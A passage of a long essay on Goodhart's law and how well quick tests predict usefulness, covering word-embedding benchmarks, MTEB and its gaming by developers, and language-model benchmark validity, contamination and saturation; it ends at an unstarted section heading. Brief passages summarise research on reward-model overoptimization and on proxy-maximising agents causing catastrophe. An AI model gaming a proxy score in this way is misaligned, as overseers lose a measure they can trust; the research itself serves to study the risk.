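Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England in the early 1970s. His memoir, *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), describes how he and a colleague had found a stable relation linking the amount of money people held to incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this work when it argued for removing direct controls on lending and relying on interest rates instead. The controls ended in 1971. Over the next two years, broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the relation implied.

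Similar relations failed in most developed countries at about that time. Goodhart noticed that the worst failure almost always involved the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In Britain that measure was broad money, and the relation for a narrower measure held up. He joked in a footnote to a 1975 conference paper that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people lean on it to control something (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

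In Goodhart's own account, the end of the controls led banks to compete for deposits with higher interest rates, and some borrowers could profit by taking out loans and redepositing the money, but nobody was trying to inflate the broad-money figure. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. The case that gave Goodhart's law its name is thus at least partly one in which conditions changed after the original relation was measured.

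The American social scientist Donald Campbell was more concerned with cheating. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979), he proposed two "pessimistic laws" about numbers that governments use to make decisions. The more an indicator matters to decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it, which can make it useless, and the more likely it is to damage the very activities that it was meant to track.

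Campbell admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to questions on the final test. Police departments under pressure to solve more crimes gave burglars lighter punishment for confessing to other burglaries, including some they probably hadn't committed. Soviet nail factories made large nails when their targets were set by weight and small ones when their targets were set by number. Campbell still thought that school tests could be valuable when teachers were teaching normally and aiming at general competence.

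The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, she was referring to examination results. Goodhart had written that regularities *tend* to collapse, and Strathern's version drops that qualification. Taken literally, her version is too strong for word similarity. When Faruqui and colleagues adjusted word vectors to fit a dictionary of paraphrases, most similarity scores rose, and sentiment classification also improved a little.

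### Four mechanisms under one name

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. In the simplest, which they call regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors, as the table of top scorers shows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall people have an advantage, but the tallest person available is unlikely to be the best player.

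Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* suggests that it is still the easiest form to deal with, using Bayes' rule. In the model above, that means multiplying each score's distance from the average by 0.8. This gives a realistic idea of how good the winner is, but it doesn't help anyone pick a better one, because the systems stay in the same order.

Extremal Goodhart happens when selection reaches values far outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for. Someone who learned in ordinary weather how measured wind speed relates to damage would underestimate the damage in a hurricane.

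In causal Goodhart, someone changes the systems instead of choosing among existing ones. Suppose pupils' marks on two tests are correlated, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, the marks may rise, but the correlation will probably weaken, because the pupils now differ less in a skill that affects both marks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar risk for a reward model, which scores another model's answers in order to train it. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better.

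Attract-Repel's random vectors also fit this description. Ordinary embeddings learn from text, which gives them both their similarity score and much other information about words. That shared source is one reason to expect the score to predict anything else. The random vectors got their score from a dictionary, without learning from text.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as a possible legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The Texarkana contractors are a better-documented case.

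### When chasing a score does damage

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the harm from chasing a score depends critically on how often very large errors occur. Such errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution and much more common under a heavy-tailed one.

In the table's model, a system that scores 5 has, on average, a target of 4 and an error of 1. The score is much more likely to come from a very good system with moderate luck than from an average system with an error of 5. When errors are heavy-tailed, an enormous score most likely comes from one enormous error, and the system may be quite ordinary.

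A rare, large error can do the same over part of the range. Suppose a bug in the scoring program gives ten extra points to one system in a thousand, at random. The correlation across all systems falls only from 0.89 to 0.86, and the top 1% still average about 2.2 on the target. But the top 0.1% are the systems the bug helped, so they average 0 on the target, the same as systems chosen at random. A researcher who checked the test on 100 systems would have a 90% chance of missing the bug.

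Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes as the score needed for selection rises without limit:

| Outcome | Correlation among top scorers | Average target of top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to 0 | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays short of its maximum |
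| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

By these definitions, the model with normal errors is benign, and so is the bug. When the threshold is far above ten points, nearly all the systems that pass are very good ones that also got the bonus, so the average target rises again. The definitions describe what happens as the threshold keeps rising, but a researcher who stops at the top 0.1% gets none of that benefit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for cases where pushing the score too far harms the target.

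Earlier proofs assumed that the error is independent of the target, and Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. Let the target have variance *a*, the error variance *b*, and the two together covariance *c*. If both are normal, the average target of systems that score above a high threshold *m* is roughly:

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) × *m*

With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0, the fraction is 0.8, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi require the target to vary more than the error, which guarantees that the fraction is positive.

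The window example breaks that condition. The task is B = g − w and the test is A = g + w, so the test equals the task plus an error of 2w, which tends to be large when task performance is poor. With variances of 0.04 for g and 0.25 for w, *a* is 0.29, *b* is 1 and *c* is −0.5, so the fraction is −0.72. Task performance therefore gets worse the harder someone selects on the test, even though every quantity is normally distributed. Selection can do damage without heavy tails if the error and the target are negatively correlated strongly enough.

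Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a case with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest where the target is lowest. The average target of the top scorers then shrinks roughly as (η/*m*)^(*b*−1), where *m* is the threshold, η is the smallest possible error and *b* now measures how quickly the tail thins out. Oddly, the target falls faster when the tail is thinner. If *b* is 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average target to a quarter. They chose this case to show what can happen, and it doesn't indicate how often it does.

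A heavy tail in the target has the opposite effect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which applies this work to general-purpose AI, reports that optimising the proxy stays useful when the target's tail is heavier than the error's. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the target's, optimising becomes useless and then harmful.

An agent that acts to maximise a proxy can do more damage than someone choosing from a list. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy describes the goal in astronomical detail. If the same agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited, it can improve on the existing state of affairs with a much cruder proxy, a result the paper calls Goldilocks' Law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes more modestly that people should validate a proxy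 under the optimisation pressure they will actually apply to it. A positive correlation among existing cases doesn't show that maximising the proxy will maximise the target.

The theorems about ever-higher thresholds don't apply literally to word similarity, because ρ can't exceed 1. The practical concern for these tests is which errors a search can find. Levy and colleagues gained little from tuning on the test itself, which suggests that choosing among ordinary settings found very few. Carrington and colleagues' search, which could stretch 300 axes and had access to the ratings, found far more.

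### Is it Goodhart's law or just a poor test?

People now cite Goodhart's law for almost any disappointing measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), for instance, applies it to AI benchmarks. The paper treats the leaking of test questions into training data as an extreme case of a wider problem, which is that a fixed test can't show how a model will perform under new conditions. The two problems are better kept separate, because leaked questions can spoil a test that used to work, whereas a test that never covered the conditions of use was inadequate from the start.

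Manheim and Garrabrant concede part of this. They write that people have stretched the term until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous, and that their own four categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed.

Regressional Goodhart is the most doubtful of the four, because the whole effect can be seen as ordinary measurement error. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, and picking a team by height doesn't make it a worse one. In the model with normal errors, the target values of systems with the same score have a spread of about 0.45, whether that score is average or extremely high.

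The correlation falls from 0.89 among all systems to 0.53 among the top 1% because the top systems are harder to tell apart, while the measure's errors stay the same size. A statistical regularity has weakened under pressure, as Goodhart said it would. Still, it seems more useful to keep his name for cases in which the pressure itself changes how the score relates to the target, because a researcher can look for that by comparing systems that people optimised for the score with systems that they didn't.

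By that standard, Chiu and colleagues' result is not an example of the law, because they hadn't selected their nine embeddings for high similarity scores. A secret list of new word pairs, rated the same way, would have protected against tuning but probably given much the same ranking. The random vectors that reached 0.54 with a dictionary are a much better example, because the same score had meant something different for vectors learned only from text.

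## Did the replacements for word similarity work better?

Researchers who distrusted word-similarity scores first looked for a better quick test. Two candidates, QVEC in 2015 and EvalRank in 2022, were published with evidence that their scores predicted task performance. As developers moved from single words to whole sentences and documents, they also began testing embeddings on large collections of tasks.

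### QVEC: matching numbers to categories

QVEC compares the numbers in an embedding with categories that people assigned by hand, so it uses no word pairs. The categories come from WordNet, which sorts nouns and verbs into 41 broad categories, such as animal, food and motion. Annotators have used these to label the words of a corpus called SemCor. Tsvetkov and colleagues took the 4,199 nouns and verbs that occur in SemCor at least five times and recorded how often each one falls into each category. For example, *chicken* is labelled as a food 67% of the time and an animal 33%, while *duck* is labelled as an animal 31% of the time and a verb of motion 69%.

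The score takes four steps:

1. Take one position in the vectors, such as the first of 300 numbers, and list its value for every word.
2. Calculate the Pearson correlation between that list and each of the 41 categories.
3. Keep the highest of the 41 correlations.
4. Do the same for every other position and add up the results.

QVEC = Σ_i max_j r(x_i, s_j)

Here x_i is the list of values at position *i*, and s_j is the list for category *j*. In one embedding with 50 numbers per word, one position matched the category of body parts with a correlation of 0.26, and its highest-valued words included *amputated*, *sprained* and *concussion*. Most matches are weaker, and skip-gram vectors with 300 numbers scored 35.9, or about 0.12 per position. Using 300 random numbers per word would give a score of roughly 10, because the best of 41 chance correlations over that many words averages about 0.03.

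Across 21 sets of vectors, QVEC had a correlation of 0.88 with sentiment classification, compared with 0.46 to 0.55 for the three similarity lists. Its correlation was also higher than theirs on metaphors (0.75, against 0.49 for MEN). On sorting newsgroup messages, MEN's correlation was slightly higher than QVEC's (0.76 against 0.74).

The 0.88 is less impressive in light of the individual scores, which Tsvetkov and colleagues print for 11 embeddings. (CBOW's sentiment score, printed as 90.0, must be a misprint for something near 81, because they rank it second, behind a score of 81.2.) Four embeddings scored badly on both QVEC and sentiment, and among the other seven the rank correlation between the two is only 0.18. The embedding with the highest QVEC score got 79.6% on sentiment, a selection loss of 1.6 points. Choosing by SimLex-999 would have lost 1.5. QVEC was much better than SimLex-999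 at separating weak embeddings from decent ones, but no better at identifying the best one.

The result also depends on the length of the vectors:

| Numbers per word | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ between QVEC and sentiment | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The headline correlation comes from the vector length at which QVEC worked best. QVEC's score is a sum, so longer vectors score higher. Tsvetkov and colleagues therefore allow comparisons only between vectors of the same length.

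A deeper problem is that QVEC depends on the choice of axes. Suppose one position follows the animal category perfectly, another follows the food category perfectly, and the two are uncorrelated and vary equally. Their QVEC score is 2. If someone rotates the axes by 45 degrees, each new position has a correlation of only 0.71 with its best category, and the score drops to 1.41. The cosines between words have not changed at all. (Stretching an axis does the reverse. It changes the cosines but not QVEC.)

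*Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer, 2016) fixed this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). QVEC-CCA finds the weighted sum of all the positions and the weighted sum of all the categories that correlate most strongly with each other, rather than matching positions one at a time, and uses that correlation as the score. Rotating or stretching the axes changes the weights but not the score, which can't exceed 1 however long the vectors are. The score's correlation with sentiment rose to 0.93.

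The grammar version of QVEC-CCA used 45 part-of-speech labels in place of the 41 categories. Its correlation with tagging was only 0.23, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 21 embeddings, even though a test based on the labels a tagger has to predict should be close to ideal. Its correlation with parsing was 0.50, or 0.63 with both kinds of category, compared with 0.68 for WordSim-353. The tagging correlation may have been low because the tagger learned from its own training text which labels each word takes, and so gained little from vectors that contained the same information.

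### EvalRank: only the closest matches count

Wang, Kuo and Li (*Just Rank*, 2022) kept the human ratings but changed what counts as a mistake. In a similarity test, a model loses points for putting two unrelated pairs in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues argue that tasks rarely depend on this order, and that similar words only need to be close together, with other words further away.

EvalRank therefore uses only the top quarter of the pairs from 13 similarity lists, which gives 5,514 pairs when each is counted in both directions. For each pair, a program ranks about 22,000 words by their cosine with the first word and records the rank of its partner. If the partners in three pairs rank 1st, 4th and 20th, the share ranked first is one third, and the mean of 1/rank is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3, or 0.43. The order of the remaining words doesn't matter. Even the best of four well-known embeddings,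 FastText, ranked the partner first in under 6% of cases.

Wang and colleagues compared EvalRank with nine similarity lists on 38 word embeddings and ten tasks. These are the rank correlations for four of the tasks, using the mean of 1/rank for EvalRank:

| Test | Sentiment of film reviews | Purpose of a citation | Type of question | Does one sentence follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
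| MEN | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Rare Word | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| EvalRank | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

EvalRank did best on most tasks, sometimes by a wide margin, though MEN beat it on the last one. However, the choice of embeddings favoured EvalRank. Half of the 38 are copies of the other half after whitening, a form of post-processing that spreads the vectors more evenly in all directions. Wang and colleagues found that whitening raises similarity scores a lot but usually leaves task performance unchanged or lowers it, so a collection that is half whitened will make similarity tests look bad. The adjusted copies in their 2019 comparison raise the same doubt.

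A test that resists whitening is still useful if developers publish whitened vectors. But this table doesn't show how much of EvalRank's lead would remain among embeddings that haven't been whitened.

### Similarity tests for whole sentences

Researchers who built sentence embeddings adopted semantic textual similarity (STS), a version of WordSim-353 in which people rate pairs of sentences instead of pairs of words. The scoring works the same way, and the scale is no clearer than WordSim-353's. On several STS datasets, raters had to give a pair a 2 if the sentences "share some details" and a 1 if they were "on the same topic".

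Sentence embeddings from the language model BERT can improve on the STS Benchmark while getting worse on a sentiment task. Averaging BERT's word vectors gives a sentence embedding that scores 47 on STS and 85% on sentiment. Whitening raises the STS score to 72 but lowers the sentiment score to 80%. Another way of getting a sentence vector from BERT scores only 20 on STS but 87% on sentiment, the highest sentiment score among the six methods that Wang and colleagues list.

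They also built a sentence version of EvalRank and tested it on 67 sentence embeddings. Because they tried it separately on the sentences from each of two similarity datasets, it is possible to see what happens when only the method of scoring changes. The table gives correlations with two sentiment tasks:

| Source of the sentences | Similarity test | EvalRank |
|---|---|---|
| STS Benchmark | 0.46 and 0.40 | 0.76 and 0.73 |
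| STR, a newer set with more careful ratings | −0.08 and −0.16 | 0.83 and 0.80 |

The best evidence for EvalRank is that the newer dataset was useless as a similarity test but very good as a source of close pairs, so the problem was more with the scoring than with the sentences. With both sources combined, EvalRank's correlations with eight classification tasks ranged from 0.44 to 0.87, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 for the STS Benchmark.

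All eight tasks train a classifier on the vectors, and most concern sentiment or opinion. They come largely from SentEval, a 2018 toolkit that combines STS datasets and classification tasks. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) point out in *MTEB* that SentEval has no search or clustering tasks, which compare the vectors directly, so no classifier can make up for badly arranged vectors.

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) tests models on eight types of task, using 58 datasets and 112 languages. In search tasks, a program ranks documents by their cosine similarity to a query, and the model scores higher when relevant documents come near the top. In clustering tasks, a program sorts texts into groups, and the score measures how well the groups match the real topics.

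Muennighoff and colleagues describe STS as a poor guide to other uses. The average scores they print for 31 models on English tasks give a more mixed picture. These are the rank correlations between STS and three other types of task, calculated from those averages:

| Task type | All 31 models | The 22 models above 75 on STS |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Clustering | 0.71 | 0.28 |
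| Search | 0.41 | −0.41 |

Across all the models, STS scores predict classification performance fairly well, probably because this collection has no whitened copies. For search, STS helps rule out the worst models, but among the good ones, higher STS scores tend to go with somewhat worse search results. The exact figures mean little because the 31 models include several sizes of the same few designs, but there is a clear reason why the correlation with search changes sign.

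Two of the families, ST5 and GTR, start from the same network and differ only in the data for their final training. ST5's final training used pairs of sentences, including some in which one sentence follows from the other, while GTR's used search queries with matching passages. At the largest size, ST5 leads on STS, 82.6 to 78.4, and GTR leads on search, 48.5 to 42.2. A question and the document that answers it are often not similar in the STS sense, so training for one task can lower scores on the other, much as a wide context window helped with MEN and hurt chunking. OpenAI's Ada Similarity model is the extreme case, scoring 78.6 on STS but 18.4 on search, lower than averaging GloVe's word vectors (21.6), though OpenAI did offer a separate model for search.

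### One average for 56 datasets

MTEB also ranked the models by their average score over 56 English datasets. The largest ST5 had both the highest average and the highest STS score, but it was 8 points behind the best model on search. A developer who needed a search engine and chose the model with the highest MTEB average would have picked the same model as one who looked only at STS. Choosing by MTEB's search scores would have avoided that 8-point loss.

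The average also depends on how many datasets of each type are included. Search had 15 and summarisation had one. If each of the seven types counts equally instead, the model that was best at search falls from third place to eighth. MTEB also averages accuracies, correlations and ranking scores together, even though a point means something different in each.

Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, examined how much such decisions matter on the newer multilingual leaderboard. They ranked models in 15 different ways, using all the datasets and then selections without redundant ones. For classification the choice hardly mattered, and correlations with the official order were 0.93 to 0.97. The correlations were 0.50 to 0.92 for search and 0.45 to 0.72 for English clustering.

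Clustering shows where the disagreement comes from. Five of the nine English datasets rank the models so similarly that Gjorgjevikj and colleagues treat them as one, and four of those five consist of scientific papers. A plain average over the nine therefore gives more than half its weight to what is effectively one test. The overlapping similarity lists on the old website for word vectors had the same flaw.

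Scores on the collection may also be a poor guide to performance on tasks outside it. *SHELF* (2026) cites FinMTEB, a set of finance tasks, as evidence that a model's general rank does not reliably predict its rank in finance. It also cites a comparison of 26 embedding models with ten language models, in which the best overall scores were close together but strengths on particular tasks differed sharply. In such cases, the order of the top models is little help in choosing one for a given job.

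MTEB solved part of the problem by testing embeddings directly on tasks. Someone who wants to search English documents can now look up scores for that task. But the overall average is again a proxy for general usefulness, and it rests on the same assumption as word-similarity scores, that quality can be measured on a single scale.

The improved tests also take much longer to run. WordSim-353 takes seconds, but the original English MTEB takes up to two days on a powerful graphics processor for a moderately large model. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025), whose multilingual successor covers more than 500 tasks and 250 languages, cut the time for the English benchmark to about three hours on a newer processor by shrinking the datasets and repeatedly removing the task whose scores were easiest to predict from the others. Smaller versions of the English tasks ranked models almost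 as the full ones did, with a ρ of 0.97, and *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) reports the same figure for a reduced set of search tasks. These results suggest that a fast test can stand in for a slow one when it is a sample of the slow one.

### What happened when developers aimed at MTEB

According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), MTEB has become the de facto reference for comparing embedding models. That gives developers a strong reason to score well on it. Many of its datasets include a training set, which anyone may train on, as well as a test set. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, who help run the benchmark, report in *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) that the highest-ranking models on the original English version got their scores by training on its tasks, and that models with lower scores might do better on new material.

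This is subtler than the leaking of test questions that troubles language-model benchmarks. A model that has trained on the training questions of a dataset hasn't seen the answers to the test, but it has practised on the same kind of text, with the same quirks. The maintainers now publish a "zero-shot score" for each model:

z = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on) / (all benchmark datasets)

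One model, for example, has a score of 95% on the current English version, which means that it trained on about two of the 41 datasets. At first the leaderboard showed only models with 100% or with unknown training data. Users objected that this punished honesty, because it hid models whose developers admitted to training on one of the datasets but still showed models whose developers disclosed nothing. The maintainers removed the filter and now show the score beside each model. They also replaced self-reported results with a central collection that others can check, and left two popular training datasets, MS MARCO and Natural Questions, out of the new English version.

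Developers can also gain points without training on anything. Many recent models accept a short instruction along with the text, and MTEB lets the developer choose one instruction per task. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tried about 40 sensible instructions for each of 11 tasks on six small models. Most published scores were above the median across these instructions for the same model and task. One model rose from fifth place to third when it was given its best instructions and the others kept theirs. Any of the six could come first if it was given its best instructions and the others their worst. Someone who compares her own model with five others in a paper can choose the instructions for all six, although a developer submitting to the leaderboard can't.

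The most ambitious remedy was a set of hidden tests. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) announced a benchmark for search in fields such as law, finance and medicine, with 20 public datasets and 13 private ones that only the maintainers can run. A large drop in score from the public to the private datasets would suggest that a model had overfitted, and some models did show a notable drop. This is the right comparison for detecting Goodhart's law, but one model's drop proves little by itself because the private datasets may just be harder, so it has to be compared with the drops of other models.

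Some of the private datasets also draw on public data. According to the announcement, one comes from TAT-QA, a published set of questions about financial reports, and another includes material from a second public dataset about finance. A developer could have trained on either source without knowing it was in the test.

The public can no longer see the comparison. By February 2026, the maintainers of MTEB had removed the private average from RTEB's main table and ranked models on the public datasets alone. At the end of November, the page for MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* still described the removal as temporary. Developers can still ask for a private evaluation. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) reports RTEB results for a new model on only 16 of the public datasets.

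Tom Aarsen, who helped create RTEB, agreed with a commenter that the best predictor of success is a private benchmark on one's own task. He said this is "the be-all-end-all, but not everyone has that data ready" (InfoQ, 2025). People who released word vectors in 2014 gave much the same reason for relying on similarity scores.

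## Do quick tests of language models predict how useful they are in practice?

Training a large language model can take months, and well before the end its developers have to choose the training text, the size of the network and many settings. They can't yet run a private test of the finished model on their own task, so they make these choices with quick tests. Later, they advertise the model with its scores on public benchmarks. Users want help with real work, such as code that a software project will accept, and measuring that takes people's time.

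### Loss on unseen text

The cheapest test needs no questions or answers. A language model reads text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Developers run it on text that they kept out of its training data and record p_i, the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

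L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p_i

If the model gave three tokens probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, the loss L is (1 + 2 + 3)/3, or 2 bits per token. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is 2^L. Here the perplexity is 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both loss and perplexity.

Loss can predict other scores very well. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of several sizes, trained with different ways of expanding the training data. Average accuracy on five tasks, plotted against loss, falls on a single curve for all the models. The paper finds the same for a second group of tasks, which includes maths problems and programming. Small models get almost all of these questions wrong, so the paper scores the models by their loss on the correct answer. That makes the second result less impressive,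 because two kinds of loss may correlate better with each other than either does with usefulness.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. The result doesn't cover models trained on different data, and the choice of data is one of the main things developers want to test.

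Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, trained 50 models of the same size, each with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), varying the training objective and the mix and filtering of the text. They then fine-tuned each model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs, they checked whether the model that scored better on a quick test before fine-tuning also did better afterwards.

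| Cheap score | Common-sense questions | Questions with documents supplied | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity at filling in missing passages | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on questions with documents, before fine-tuning | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so a developer would have done better to choose the model with the worse ordinary perplexity. The training objectives probably explain this. Some versions were trained to predict the next token, others to fill in gaps, and others to do a mixture of both. Training on next-token prediction improves ordinary perplexity, but Zeng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on filling in gaps helps with fine-tuning. If so, changing the training objective had a similar effect to changing the context window in Chiu and colleagues' experiment, which raised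 the similarity score but lowered chunking performance.

A classifier that combined five scores from quick tests picked the better of two models about 73% to 75% of the time. It was right about 90% of the time for the fifth of pairs that ended up furthest apart in performance, but hardly better than guessing for the fifth that ended up closest. The best model was always among its top seven or eight, so it is useful for drawing up a shortlist, much like word-similarity scores.

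Changing an ordinary training setting can also lower a model's loss but make it perform worse later. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. Models with lower loss usually reasoned better after fine-tuning. But in three of the five groups of models, some models with lower loss did worse, and the setting with the lowest loss didn't always lead to the best performance.

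### Trying things out on small models

Developers also save money by testing an idea on a small model and assuming that the result will hold for a large one. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested this assumption by training 1,050 models, using 25 collections of text, 14 model sizes up to a billion parameters, and three random starting points. For each pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. When the small models had 150 million parameters, this was true for about 80% of the 300 pairs.

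How well this works depends on the test. Very small models could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only partly trained full-size models predicted results better than guessing. Magnusson and colleagues found that the predictable tests tended to be those where scores varied little between repeated runs but widely between different collections of training data.

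It also helps to score the tests by the probability a model gives the right answer, rather than by accuracy. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and a wrong answer 30%. Better training text raises the right answer's probability to 25%. The model still gets the question wrong, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the higher probability shows the improvement. With scores of this kind, Magnusson and colleagues could predict over 80% of the choices on several well-known benchmarks using 0.01% of the computing power. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also found that such scores give smoother trends than accuracy. Where the trend was clear, the batch size (how many examples the model processes between updates) with the best scores was also the one with the lowest loss on unseen text.

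Small models can help select training text. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used models with 125 million to 760 million parameters to select training text for a 760-million-parameter model. On both tasks, every model's selection beat a random one. But the benefit began to shrink once the small model used only a quarter of the large one's computing power, so getting the full benefit saved a fairly modest amount of computing power.

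Lourie and colleagues argue that small experiments have a bad reputation mainly because researchers don't tune them enough. They looked for a regular relation between model size and loss among models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't find one. With 64 combinations the relation was visible, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately. Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who compares two small models of different designs using a handful of settings may therefore favor one design only because the settings happened to suit it better.

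Most of these experiments use one quick test to predict another. Magnusson and colleagues could predict a larger model's multiple-choice scores from small models' results, but this doesn't show whether those scores reflect how useful the larger model is to its users.

### How benchmarks are made

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from leading conferences for keywords, which left 2,189. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts read those and decided which to include. The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring, and what its makers claimed about it.

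- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures what its makers say it measures.
- 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

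These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review examined how researchers built and defended their benchmarks, but did not test whether the scores predict usefulness in practice. A badly explained test can still be useful, as WordSim-353 was for ruling out poor embeddings. But if fewer than a third of the papers made any comparison with a realistic setting, users of most benchmarks have little evidence of whether theirs is useful.

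Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics competition, as an example of how convenient material can mislead. AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score therefore wouldn't show how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam, and the organisers rejected any that a leading model could already answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). This selection was therefore part of the reason models scored low at first. GPT-4o got 2.7%, while chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests.

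The same filter lets mistakes through, because a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong answer key appears to have failed. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have wrong keys and models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps a fifth of the sound questions but nearly all the faulty ones, so faulty questions make up about 21% of the finished test. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible, so a physicist who answered all 99 correctly would score about 84%.

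### Leaked questions and full marks

If test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, the model may remember answers it couldn't have worked out. Researchers call this contamination, and Bean and colleagues expect it even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower version, in which no question leaks but researchers keep the methods that do well on a popular benchmark, until those methods suit that benchmark in particular.

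One of Bean and colleagues' examples is GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Scores dropped significantly when other researchers wrote similar new questions, which Bean and colleagues think was probably due to contamination. They still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but object more to treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that most systems score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Scores can approach the maximum quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, in March 2026. At launch, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

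That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Changing the setup moved one model's score by nearly 30 points, much more than the 9-point gap between the two models on the standard setup. The test still separates models on the standard setup, but comparing scores from different setups would tell us very little.

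A model can get a nearly perfect score on a test and still be unreliable. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of each question.

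The two figures differ because models don't always fail on the same questions. A model that always failed the same 3% would score 97% however many times it had to repeat the test. If it instead had an independent 3% chance of failing on each try, it would get a question right five times in a row only 0.97⁵, or about 86%, of the time. Someone who gives a model the same kind of job every day needs to know how often it succeeds on every try, but most benchmarks report only how often it succeeds on a single try.

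### Code that passes its tests

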